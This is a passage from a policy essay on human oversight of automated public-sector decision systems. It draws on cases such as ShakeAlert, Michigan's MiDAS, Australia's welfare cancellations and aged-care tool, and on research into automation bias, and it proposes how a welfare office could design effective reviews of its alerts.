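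On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert, the warning system run by the US Geological Survey (USGS), issued an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. *USGS Earthquake Alert Inquiry* (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, 2025) contains a letter complaining that the alert reached people hundreds of miles away, including in the San Francisco Bay Area. A USGS geophysicist thought it was probably the agency's first report of an entirely non-existent earthquake, according to Reuters' *Nevada quake report was false, blaming automatic system's error* (2025).

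*New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (USGS, 2026) attributes the false alert to a combination of faults. The software wrongly identified data from five seismometers as one earthquake. Three gave false readings because of a communications failure between Reno and the data centres. A fourth was defective, and the fifth, in a town, picked up local noise.

ShakeAlert needs data from at least four sensors, spaced about 20 kilometres apart, before it issues an alert, as Fox 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* (2025) reports. This requirement prevents one broken instrument from causing a false alert. It works less well when several readings share a fault, just as two checks of the same travel records can repeat one mistake. A single communications failure produced three false readings, so one more was enough to reach the minimum.

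The agency's staff are on watch around the clock. After the alert went out, they examined the data, found that the alert was false and removed the event from the agency's web pages, but people had already been frightened. Their more important work comes before an alert, when they decide how many sensors must detect an event and how strong the signals must be to trigger one.

In January 2026 the USGS said it was still working on the safeguards, including how the software recognises and processes false triggers. It also intends to keep detection and delivery extremely fast, so the improvement has to come from better automatic tests rather than from a person approving each warning.

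The threshold rule supports this arrangement. If failing to warn people of a real earthquake does 50 times as much harm as a false warning, the threshold is 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%. The ratio would fall if false alarms were so frequent that people began to ignore warnings. But a warning takes nothing away from any particular person, and people find out within a minute or so whether the ground is shaking.

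### MiDAS: no official, although there was time

Michigan's unemployment agency faced no such time pressure. Its MiDAS system, introduced in October 2013, searched unemployment claims for fraud, partly by comparing them with employers' records. A federal appeals court described how it worked in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), based on the account of claimants who sued. The software sent a questionnaire to each flagged person and could issue a finding of fraud if the person didn't answer within ten days. Some questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped using because they no longer claimed benefits. The penalty could be four times the disputed amount, on top of repayment.

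In 2017 the agency completed a review of its fraud findings from the system's first two years and reported the errors separately:

| How the agency made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| By software alone | About 40,000 | 85% |
| With some staff involvement | About 22,600 | 44% |

An earlier review of some of the fully automated findings had put their error rate even higher, at 93%.

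Findings that involved staff were wrong about half as often as automated ones, but this difference does not measure exactly how much the staff contributed, because the agency did not assign cases at random and those that reached staff may have been different to begin with. An error rate of 44% is also very poor for an accusation of fraud. With the costs in the earlier suspension example, an office would need 60% of its findings to be right, but only 56% of those that involved staff and 15% of the automated ones were. A penalty of four times the benefit would require a much higher threshold.

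The answers to all five questions supported having an official take over before any finding of fraud. Deciding whether someone committed fraud requires judging what they knew or intended, which a mismatch between two records cannot establish. The penalty could ruin a household, and taking another week would not have put anyone in danger. An official could have learned by telephone that an employer had entered the wrong dates. The same software handled every claim, so its mistakes affected tens of thousands of people.

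*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* emphasises who bears the loss from a false alert. It contrasts Michigan, where claimants bore it, with Los Angeles County, which uses a predictive system to offer help to people at risk of homelessness. If a prediction there is wrong, the county has spent money on someone who would have managed without help. An authority can therefore tolerate much weaker predictions when it bears the loss from its own errors.

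The article also found that a single administrative decision activated MiDAS, but reversing it took nine years and a settlement of 20 million dollars. An authority that starts without an official in place may find it hard to add one later, which is a reason to start with one and remove the role later if the results justify it.

### Spain's automated reports: an official after an objection

Spain's labour inspectorate can issue some infringement reports without an inspector. A royal decree of 2021 allows software to compare official databases, identify an apparent breach of labour or social security rules, and produce a report that proposes a fine. The employer can object, and the file goes to an inspector if the employer relies on facts that are not in the report, argues that the report describes the facts inadequately, or claims it was unable to defend itself. A separate authority formally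 imposes the fine, but no inspector has to examine the facts unless the employer raises one of these objections.

This arrangement suits breaches that the records alone can establish, such as an employer's late registration. The decision then needs little judgement, and the authority can cancel or refund a fine. Many employers also have an accountant who opens official letters and knows how to answer them. Inspectors can spend the time they save on matters that no database shows, such as an unguarded machine.

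Having an official review a report only after the employer objects is less suitable where records are incomplete or the employer is less able to contest the report. The owner of a small café may pay a fine she does not owe because professional advice would cost more. Suppose the software produces 10,000 reports and 500 of them are wrong. If 40% of the wrongly accused employers object and every objection succeeds, inspectors correct 200 reports and 300 employers pay fines they do not owe. An authority that counted only successful objections would estimate its error rate at 2% when it was really 5%.

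The inspectorate could measure the difference by having inspectors check a random sample of reports that nobody objected to. An authority that waits for objections needs such a sample more than others do, because otherwise it learns about errors only from the people most able to complain.

The same design would be hard to justify for the welfare office. A recipient in hospital could not object in time and would lose her income while she was there. If the office did use the design, it should at least keep paying until an official had dealt with the objection.

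### Airline passengers: an official before any contact

Under the EU's rules on air passenger data, an official must review each match before anyone outside the screening unit hears about the passenger.

The official takes over this early because contact can itself cause harm. A passenger taken aside by border guards may miss a connection, and her colleagues may suspect her of wrongdoing. An apology afterwards does not undo either harm. Most matches are also wrong, so without the review, most of the people stopped would have done nothing to attract attention.

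Staff usually have time to examine a match before the aircraft lands, because airlines send passenger data 24 to 48 hours before departure and again when boarding has closed. They can see, for example, that a passenger shares a name with a suspect but is 40 years older. The review has to be quicker for a last-minute booking on a short flight, and the unit needs enough staff on duty at night.

An authority that wants its officials to read the travel details of fewer innocent people has to improve its matching criteria, because having an official step in later would not reduce the number of wrong matches.

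### How Australian software dropped a discretion

In the Australian compliance framework, software removed a choice that the law had given to officials, even though officials took part in every case.

The framework started in 2018. A job seeker who misses a requirement without a valid reason can receive a demerit. After five demerits and two assessments of what she can manage, she may enter the "penalty zone". She loses one week's payment for her first failure there and two weeks' payment for her second. After the third, her payment is cancelled, and she has to wait four weeks and apply again.

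Under the original law, the authority "must" impose the penalty if the person had persistently failed to meet her obligations and had no reasonable excuse. In April 2022, Parliament changed "must" to "may". Even when a person had no reasonable excuse, officials now had to decide whether cancellation was an appropriate response. The government's explanation of the bill gave the example of a person who misses a morning appointment but attends later the same day.

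The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the software never changed. Officials at Services Australia considered whether there was a reasonable excuse. If they decided there wasn't, they recorded the failure, and the system immediately cancelled the payment. The software did not prompt them to consider whether cancellation was appropriate, and they did not consider this on their own. Between April 2022 and July 2024, this led to 985 unlawful cancellations affecting 964 people.

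An authority could have concluded that this process had a human in the loop, because an official examined each case, often after speaking to the person. But the official decided only about the excuse, and the software determined the penalty. An authority choosing a hand-over point therefore has to specify which question the official answers, as well as at what stage she answers it.

*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* describes the general problem that writing rules into software moves discretion from officials to the people who build the system, who may not realise they have it. An official at a counter can soften a rule for one person, but once a programmer has written the rule into software, only a redesign can soften it.

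The mistake began with the drafting of the law. The employment department saw the amendment as a way to reflect existing practice, so it expected no change to its processes. Its policy staff assumed its lawyers understood how the automation worked, and the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood the new wording. Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" and described a meeting as "critically important". After that meeting, the department repeated that it intended no change, and the Ombudsman found no record of further concerns.

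Quality checks did not catch the error either. The department tested whether the software followed its business rules, but those rules were out of date. Services Australia looked for decisions that legislation did not support, but assumed that automatic cancellation was lawful. In September 2023, outside lawyers advising on another matter noticed the problem. The department received draft advice in March 2024 but did not pause the cancellations until July. The Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that the department had chosen to leave the risk with job seekers during those months.

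Commonwealth Ombudsman figures show that the harm fell disproportionately on First Nations people, who made up 46% of those with unlawful cancellations but on average only 16% of the people using the employment service. By December 2025 the government had repaid 604 people a total of about 873,000 Australian dollars, about 1,445 dollars each. Those figures cover only one legal provision. Economic Justice Australia, a legal advocacy group, has estimated that about 310,000 people had payments unlawfully cancelled between 2020 and 2024, according to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026).

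Under the Ombudsman's guidance on automated decisions, a system must not constrain officials in exercising discretion. The Ombudsman acknowledges that Australian courts have not clearly settled whether a person must exercise every discretion, and tells agencies to take independent legal advice before automating one. An authority can list every "may" in the law and find the screen where an official makes that choice. In the Australian case, a second screen could have offered cancellation, a smaller penalty or none, with a space for the reason. No option should have been preselected. The authority should repeat the exercise whenever the law changes, and compare the software with both the new text and its own internal rules.

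The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations accepted the second report's recommendations in its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025). The government also announced 44 million dollars, mostly for officials who will consider each person's circumstances before a payment is reduced or cancelled. But the Antipoverty Centre, a campaign group, told The Point that extra staff would make no difference to people whose payments are suspended by providers. The framework produces about 2.7 million suspension notices a year.

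The new officials may have no say over an earlier adverse action, the suspension of payments. In the penalty zone, the system automatically suspends a payment as soon as a provider reports a failure, before anyone has investigated it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman recommends reviewing this practice and would ideally give people five days to respond before the suspension. An official who decides only on the final cancellation cannot prevent someone from going without money during the suspension.

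### The aged-care tool that assessors cannot override

A second Australian dispute concerns people applying for help rather than monitoring, but it raises the same question about where an official should take over. Since November 2025, assessors have interviewed older people who want care at home and entered their answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool. Algorithms then determine each person's funding level and priority. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing confirms in its *Statement on automated administration actions* (2025) that decisions on the funding level for ongoing home support are automated.

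In Australian aged care, the assessor does her work before the software runs and cannot change its result. What she notices in the person's kitchen counts only if the form has a place for it. The eight funding levels range from about 10,700 to 78,100 Australian dollars a year. According to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*, an error of one level can change a person's funding by roughly 5,300 to 20,000 dollars a year.

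Assessors lost the power to override the tool through a decision made before the 2024–25 budget, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. The argument for the change is that two people with the same needs should receive the same funding, and they may not if one assessor is more generous than the other. But an algorithm can be consistent and still set funding too low, and this one's accuracy remains uncertain. *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, shows that the department collected 22,002 assessments in a 2023 pilot to develop the classification. Those assessments helped build the tool but do not show whether the finished version gives the right answers. The Aged Care Guide reports evidence to the Senate that the algorithm itself was never trialled before its introduction.

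The Ombudsman reported on 26 October 2026 that the department had administered the system unreasonably. One family had complained that their mother, who has a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months. Socialmag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) points out that the inquiry did not measure the algorithm's clinical accuracy, so neither the complaint nor the report shows how often the results are wrong. The Ombudsman recommended an independent clinical evaluation and a change in the law to let assessors replace the algorithm's result where appropriate.

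A Senate committee has since called for the same change to be made immediately, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, and an opposition bill would make it. The government has promised an independent review of the assessments, due in the first half of 2027, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. It also expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

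A later review would help only people who recognise the error and ask for a correction. The assessor has already met the person and could explain on the same day why the algorithm's result does not fit. If the department worries about consistency, it could require a written reason for each override and compare the rates between assessors. The department could also learn from the overrides where the algorithm regularly goes wrong, which it cannot do while assessors have no way to record their disagreement.

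## Making the official's review effective

An assessor in Australian aged care may see an error she has no power to correct. It is also common for an official who can overrule the software to miss its mistakes, or to overrule it when it is right. An authority therefore needs to know how well people review a machine's output and which working conditions help them.

### Three kinds of oversight policy

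Most rules on human oversight assume that people can do this work. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other texts from around the world and found three approaches.

| Approach | Texts | Example | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by machine | 20 | Article 22 of the GDPR | A token human role is enough to avoid the restriction |
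| Stress the official's discretion | 14 | Canada's directive on automated decisions | People often overrule the software in the wrong cases |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | Nobody has defined "meaningful" |

Twelve of the laws in the first group also let people ask for human intervention after an automated decision, a safeguard with the same weaknesses as Spain's reviews after an objection. In the second group, ten of the 14 texts concern American risk assessments in criminal justice and child welfare, whose developers and users present the freedom to disagree with a score as a safeguard. The texts in the third group suggest that officials should be able to overrule the system, understand how it works and consider all the relevant information, but none provides a standard for judging whether officials do so.

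Green argues that most of the evidence is against all three approaches. An agency usually buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, and then asks the same staff to catch its errors, even though judging someone else's prediction can be harder than making one.

This argument applies only partly to monitoring. The hypothetical welfare office uses a detector because nobody could read a million records, not because the detector is good at deciding who has moved abroad. Only 18.4% of its alerts are correct. A clerk with a tenancy agreement in front of her can easily do better on a single file if she has time to read it.

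The second part of the critique concerns blame. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system had matched him with the wrong person. The companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the chief and the companies bore more of the responsibility, because they had chosen to use such a system. An oversight rule can also help an agency promote an algorithm and then play down its role when challenged. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for assessing job seekers as objective and precise, but when critics objected, it called the result a mere "second opinion" for staff to review.

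A 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court has a similar problem. The court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence in the case partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and this reasoning does not apply to those sentences.

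Green therefore proposes that agencies justify an algorithm before they use it. An agency would first have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision at all. Some uses would be prohibited however accurate the system was. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how far independent tests support the algorithm. It would also have to run experiments, first with members of the public and then with the officials who would use the system, to show that people can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. In a comparable procedure, Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

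Asking for proof in advance is reasonable when an alert can lead to someone losing her income. The welfare office could give its officials 200 old alerts with known answers and count how many they judge correctly. This test would cost little, but officials may read more carefully when they know they are being tested. Green would leave decisions to people alone unless research shows that an algorithm helps. But without software, a monitoring office can usually check only a small sample, as the farm agencies did when they inspected 5% of farmers.

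### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. An official makes an error of commission when she follows a wrong alert despite evidence against it, for example by stopping a payment even though the file contains last week's payslip from a local employer. She makes an error of omission when she overlooks a problem because the system raised no alert. People can also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice after seeing the system err, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

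London police, for example, were overconfident in facial recognition. According to research that Green cites, officers judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as the matches were.

In a Dutch experiment, by contrast, participants who were told that a prediction of a teacher's performance came from an algorithm followed it no more than those told it came from a human expert. The prediction conflicted with other evidence. In a second experiment, participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. When the researchers repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants, they again found no special deference to the algorithm, but they also found no ethnic difference. They suggested that the Dutch childcare benefits scandal,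 then recent, had made civil servants more alert to discrimination.

These experiments compare trust in a machine with trust in an expert, so they do not rule out that people trust both too much. It makes little difference to a flagged person whether the official would have believed a colleague just as readily.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre examined discrimination more directly. In its study, 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from either a system that discriminated or one designed to be fair. Participants were equally likely to follow either system, so their review did not prevent the discrimination. A likely reason is that discrimination is hard to see in a single file. A rejection may look plausible until someone compares it with a hundred others, which an official who handles one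 file at a time cannot do.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

The best evidence that staff can catch a machine's errors comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline staff take reports of suspected abuse or neglect and decide whether to send a social worker to investigate. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. For each child, it estimates from public records the risk that the authorities will later place the child outside the home and the risk of another report. It converts both risks into scores from 1 to 20 and shows staff the family's highest score. If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

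After the launch, the county discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zero, so the tool had calculated some scores from incorrect data. Using data on 11,802 reports, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made. The fault was a rare opportunity because no ethics committee would allow researchers to show staff wrong scores about real children on purpose.

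The tool influenced which reports staff investigated, although the overall share stayed at about 45% after its introduction. Among families whose correct score called for the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%. But staff did not follow the tool blindly.

| Reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All reports with the mandatory label | 66% |
| Reports that had the mandatory label by mistake | 57% |
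| Displayed score of 11 to 15, when the correct score was higher | Almost 60% |
| Other reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15 | About 30% |

Staff were good at spotting families whose risk the tool had understated. When the correct score called for the mandatory label, they sent cases for investigation about as often whether the screen showed that score or a much lower one. They were worse at spotting overstated risk. Outside the highest scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no strong sign that staff corrected for it. Even when the tool had applied the mandatory label by mistake, staff sent more than half of the cases for investigation.

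An overstated risk score is the equivalent of a false alert in monitoring, so the hotline results are least encouraging in the cases where a flagged person most needs the official to catch the error. Some of the families whose risk was overstated may still have needed a visit, because even a correctly calculated score is only a prediction and the caller may have described something that no database contained.

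Another weakness of the recalculation is that some scores changed because information about the family had changed since the call, for example when the authorities identified a different person as the suspected abuser. But the social workers' later findings support the main result. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers offered services to more than half of those whose score was too low and to only 15% of the others.

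De-Arteaga and colleagues identify several likely reasons for the staff's success. The staff could hear what the caller said and look up the original records, which were correct even when the tool's inputs were not. They had also done the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to read those records. The researchers could not vary these conditions, and they ask whether people who start the job after such a tool is in place would perform as well.

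### Judges and admissions officers

Research on American judges has found little sign of automation bias. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews studies of risk scores in decisions on bail, sentencing and parole. The strongest was a randomised trial with 1,891 cases, in which judges received an algorithm's recommendation in only some cases. They followed the recommendations 70% of the time but made about as many mistakes with them as without them, both in detaining people who would not have reoffended and in releasing people who did.

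Judges might have reached the same decisions without the algorithm, so the 70% figure does not by itself show that they relied on it. The comparison group is more informative, and it shows no measurable effect of the recommendations on errors. In Virginia, judges used the scores less over time, whereas growing automation bias would have led them to use the scores more.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. They did not search the literature systematically, and most of the studies they reviewed come from the United States. Green agrees that judges often depart from the scores but regards this as a different kind of failure. Judges in several American jurisdictions have overruled recommendations to release defendants, and have treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

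An analysis of 62 judges, included in the 2026 review, helps to explain how both views can be right. The judges who did better than the algorithm used relevant information from outside the score. They were less likely to release defendants when the case file contained aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. Less successful judges also used outside information, but they tended to detain people with an address in another state, which was a poor guide to how those people would behave.

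Judges who decide without a score are not a safe standard of comparison either. Another study in the review found that judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. An authority that removes a flawed algorithm may therefore return to human decisions whose flaws nobody has measured.

In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether a score sways experts. Their experiment took place at a selective American university that received 19,545 applications. They trained two models that were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores to 73% of applicants. Admissions officers saw one of the two scores for each applicant, chosen at random. The researchers could therefore compare the effects of a higher and a lower score without giving anybody a score they knew to be less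 accurate.

Where the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the admission rate by only 0.42 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Given its margin of error, the experiment cannot exclude an effect of up to about 1.1 points. Because only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, that would raise their chances by roughly a quarter. But the officers clearly did not let the score decide. They also had essays and recommendation letters to read, and the university used the scores only to help them direct their attention.

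### Why the findings conflict

One reason is that the studies concern different kinds of question. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, most research on automation bias deals with diagnosis, where there is a fact to establish, such as whether an engine has failed. Research on algorithm aversion mostly deals with forecasts, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Nobody can be sure of a forecast, so experts may find it easier to prefer their own. Whether a welfare recipient has moved abroad is a question of fact, so the reassuring results about judges may not apply to the officials who review monitoring alerts.

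Officials also differ in their access to other evidence. Judges, hotline staff and admissions officers had a full file or a person's account to consider. A police officer who compares a face in a crowd with a photograph has little other evidence. A welfare official who sees only the detector's summary is in a similar position, even if her job title suggests more responsibility.

The studies also measure different things. An experiment may test whether people change their answer, whether they change it in the right cases, or whether the final decision treats groups equally. The judges in the randomised trial often disagreed with the algorithm, but this did not improve their decisions. Frequent disagreement does not prove that officials are correcting mistakes, so an authority that wants fewer wrongful suspensions has to count them.

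Working conditions may partly explain why officials rely too much on automated output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) lists causes that include tiredness, workload, task complexity, poor training, screen design and whether people must answer for the outcome. The AI Act requires the developer to make reviewers aware of this bias, but most of the causes depend on the authority that uses the system, which decides, for example, how many officials to hire.

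### How many minutes an alert gets

The welfare office can calculate in advance whether its officials will have time to review the alerts. An official might need 20 minutes to open the travel record, compare it with wages and tenancy, read earlier letters and write down a reason. For 24,400 alerts, that is about 8,130 hours, or the work of 5.4 officials at 1,500 hours a year each.

If it employs two, they have 3,000 hours between them, or 7.4 minutes per alert.

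| Arrangement | Hours | Officials |
|---|---|---|
| Review all 24,400 alerts for 20 minutes each | 8,133 | 5.4 |
| Compare records for 5 minutes, then review the remaining 8,255 alerts for 20 minutes each | 4,785 | 3.2 |
| Review all 24,400 alerts for 7.4 minutes each | 3,000 | 2 |
| Review only 9,000 alerts, for 20 minutes each | 3,000 | 2 |

Rushed reviews mainly harm people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose officials clear 80% of the 19,900 false alerts when they have 20 minutes for each, but only half when they have 7.4 minutes. The number of false alerts they fail to clear rises from 3,980 to 9,950. In both cases, the records would show that an official examined every file.

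With only two officials, the office should send them no more than 9,000 alerts a year. It can raise the threshold or add a quick comparison first, though even the comparison leaves more work than two people can do. Both measures increase the number of misses, but that loss can be estimated and, unlike a review that officials had no time to carry out, defended openly.

The problem grows with the size of the programme. Traditional Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people, receives more than a billion claims a year from doctors, hospitals and other providers. If software flagged one claim in a thousand and each alert took 20 minutes to review, a million alerts a year would occupy 222 officials. Medicare's Fraud Prevention System, which has screened claims since 2011, looks for providers with suspicious billing patterns and ranks them for investigators. An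 investigator can examine many of a provider's claims together. This reduces the number of files, and a pattern across hundreds of claims is better evidence than one odd bill.

The welfare office could group alerts by their likely cause. Officials would need 5,000 hours to review one by one the 15,000 false alerts caused by missing records of return journeys, but an official who noticed the common cause might be able to obtain those records in a week or two.

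### A first judgement without the score

An official who sees the system's score first may spend her time looking for reasons to agree with it. The authority can instead ask for her own view before showing her the score. Green, though sceptical of oversight in general, considers this one of the more promising ideas, because experiments have found that making a preliminary decision can improve the result.

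This is difficult in monitoring because the official has the file only because the system flagged it, so she already knows the system's result. One solution is to mix in files that raised no alert, without telling officials which they are. For every ten alerts, the office could add one file chosen at random from the other recipients. This would add 2,440 reviews and about 810 hours of work, and officials would read the records of people who had not been flagged. But an official could no longer assume that every file in her queue was suspicious.

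The official would use the original records to answer a factual question, such as where the recipient was living in March. She would see the alert only after saving her answer. If the two differed, she would have to explain which evidence was stronger. SNCF similarly preferred that its video software not mark the suspicious part of an image.

A first judgement can also make people stubborn. In a laboratory study described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. An official may therefore stick to a wrong first answer even when the alert is right. The office could send disagreements to a colleague who has seen neither answer.

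### Facts the software did not have

A reviewer who sees only the detector's inputs can check little more than its arithmetic. Allegheny's staff could also use a telephone call and the original records, and Australia's officials could use their conversations with job seekers.

For each type of alert, the authority should list the facts that would settle whether the alert is correct and give officials access to them. The welfare official needs the recipient's telephone number, recent wage and tenancy records, and permission to ask about a hospital stay. The screen should show the records themselves, with dates and sources, because a summary such as "residence doubtful" would repeat the conclusion she is supposed to check.

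More information does not always help, as with the judges who gave too much weight to an address in another state. The authority should tell reviewers which facts have proved useful and which have not. A foreign surname, for instance, is not evidence that someone has left the country, but a tired official might treat it as confirmation.

Explanations of how the software reached its result are less useful than many policymakers hope. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust a recommendation more even when it was wrong. Allegheny's tool gave no explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that if the screen had displayed the tool's inputs, staff might have noticed the false zeros, or they might have believed them and stopped looking at the original records. A safer design would put the detector's input next to the source record and highlight any difference. For example,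 "No return flight found" would appear beside a payslip dated two weeks after the departure.

### Reasons for accepting as well as rejecting

Many authorities ask for a reason only when an official disagrees with the system. Allegheny required a supervisor's approval to leave a high-scoring case uninvestigated, but not to investigate one. This may be sensible when the greater danger is leaving a child at risk. In a welfare office, the same rule would make it quicker to suspend a flagged payment than to leave it alone, which would give officials who are behind with their work a reason to suspend it.

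Requiring reasons for both answers removes that difference and may also make the review more careful. *Computer Says No* (2021) summarises research finding that people who feel accountable for their decisions examine them more thoroughly and take in more information, which reduces automation bias. But Green notes that written justifications for overruling an algorithm still need testing in practice.

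To accept or reject an alert, the official should have to cite a fact from outside it. "The system shows a departure in March" would not be enough to accept an alert, but "the landlord confirms that she gave up the flat on 3 March" would. To reject one, the official might write "wages from a local bakery every week since April". If each note takes a minute, 24,400 alerts require another 407 hours, which the office has to include in its staffing unless the 20 minutes already allow for it.

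A list of standard reasons helps the office count results, but officials can click the first item as easily as they can click "accept", without properly reviewing the alert. A short free-text field alongside the list makes this harder. Supervisors should also read a sample of accepted alerts, because rejected ones already attract attention.

Fear of being held accountable can also lead officials to make the wrong decision. If managers question every payment that an official leaves in place but never question a suspension, she will protect herself by suspending payments. The office should treat an honest, well-explained mistake the same way whether she wrongly suspended a payment or wrongly left it in place.

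### Power to stop the system

An official can close a single false alert. But if she finds the same error in file after file, closing her own alerts does not help the people whose files are in her colleagues' queues, so she needs a way to stop the faulty rule. The AI Act will require a stop function, but it will be of little use if staff fear the consequences of using it.

Gaube and colleagues point out that people can intervene only if they know when action is necessary and have the means to take it. They warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to do so. Detroit's investigators could have checked the match more carefully, but they had not chosen the system, which had a very high error rate.

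The welfare office could let any reviewer pause alerts of one type for two working days. The reviewer would attach at least three examples that appear to share a fault. The head of the unit would then have to fix the rule, narrow it or restart it with a written reason. Payments would continue during the pause. If the alerts turned out to be correct, the delay would have cost the office less than 30 euros for each recipient who had moved, at 100 euros a week.

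Managers may worry that staff will pause rules to avoid work. They can limit how often one person may pause the same rule without new evidence, but they should not take away the power to pause rules after a few mistaken pauses. If reviewers rightly reject most alerts of one type month after month, the rule is at fault. Green argues that an agency should improve or abandon an algorithm that needs constant correction, rather than present the corrections as proof of safety.

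### Training and practice

Telling officials about automation bias is worthwhile but not enough. Green cites research in which the bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to check the system. Laux and Ruschemeier fear that developers will treat the AI Act's awareness requirement as merely a duty to print a notice. They also see a risk that reviewers will over-correct, rejecting good alerts because they have learned to distrust the machine. In the welfare office, this would mean payments to people who no longer qualify, and in child protection it could mean leaving a child in danger.

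Training should teach officials how the particular system goes wrong. They could work through 50 old alerts, some correct and some false, and find out after each one whether it was correct. A reviewer who has seen ten false alerts caused by missing return-flight records is more likely to recognise another. The set should also include correct alerts that looked doubtful, so that officials do not learn to reject everything.

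New staff need practice without the detector. Allegheny's staff had learned to read the records before anyone gave them a score, but after a few years of automation an office may have nobody left with that experience. Green mentions research showing that human skills can deteriorate when machines take over parts of a task. The welfare office could have recruits assess files without alerts for their first month, and have experienced officials assess a few this way each week. An office that relies on temporary staff, as the British child benefit checks did, will find this difficult.

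### Targets and dull work

An official who must close 60 files in a seven-hour day has about seven minutes for each. If she spends 20 minutes on a difficult one, she has to hurry through two others. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, research associates time pressure, among other conditions, with greater reliance on automated advice. Robodebt's volume targets created this kind of pressure.

The office still needs to count files to plan its staffing, but it should not use the count to judge individual officials. If the queue grows, managers should hire people, raise fewer alerts or let some alerts wait while payments continue. They could measure quality by having a second official recheck a sample of files without seeing the first decision. A supervisor should also ask questions when an official closes a complicated file in 90 seconds, whatever the decision.

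Even without targets, reviewing alerts can be tedious. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-month study of eight university tutors who checked an AI assistant's conversations with statistics students. Each tutor reviewed at least five conversations a week, far fewer than the alerts in an official's queue. They still found the work repetitive and missed contact with students and colleagues. Their biggest problem was that they could not see whether their corrections had any effect, because the lecturer used them to update the assistant only once.

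The researchers changed the screen so that tutors could filter the conversations and share interesting ones with each other. Both changes helped, but the tutors remained unsure whether their work mattered. Eight tutors are too few to say much about officials in general, and their mistakes could not deprive anyone of income. But the welfare office can easily copy the remedy for that uncertainty by telling each official what happened after her decisions, for instance that the recipient she telephoned was in hospital, or that the rule she questioned now excludes journeys with no recorded return.

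## Protecting the person who is flagged

An official may have no record of a fact that would clear a welfare recipient, such as a six-week hospital stay. The recipient could supply that fact, but only if she knows about the alert, understands it and can reach someone with the power to act on her answer.

### Notice

An authority can announce publicly that it runs a monitoring system, write to the people it flags, or do both. A public announcement takes little effort and doesn't warn any individual in advance, but few people will read it. The SyRI legislation required only an announcement in the Dutch Government Gazette before each project, and access to the register of risk notifications for those who asked. As The Hague District Court (2020) noted, nobody had to tell a person that the register contained a notification about her, so she would have had to ask without knowing whether one existed.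 The notification could stay there for two years, and police and prosecutors could learn of it on request.

Many Australian agencies do not even make the general announcement. In October 2025 the country's information commissioner searched the websites of 23 agencies legally allowed to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they automated decisions, and ten did not mention the subject, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*. One regulator stated that it used no AI without human oversight, although a program calculated fees in its online portal. The statement may have been accurate, since a simple calculator is not AI, but it would not have helped anyone charged the wrong fee learn that a program had calculated it.

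The main choice with individual letters is when to send them. An early letter lets people clear up mistakes, but if the welfare office wrote to all 24,400 flagged recipients, it would worry 19,900 who had not moved. A letter may also warn someone who has something to hide. An inspectorate can justify waiting if an employer would otherwise send undeclared workers home before the visit. The welfare office does not have this reason to wait, because a recipient cannot delete a travel record. It should write when the clerk's comparison has not settled whether the recipient has moved.

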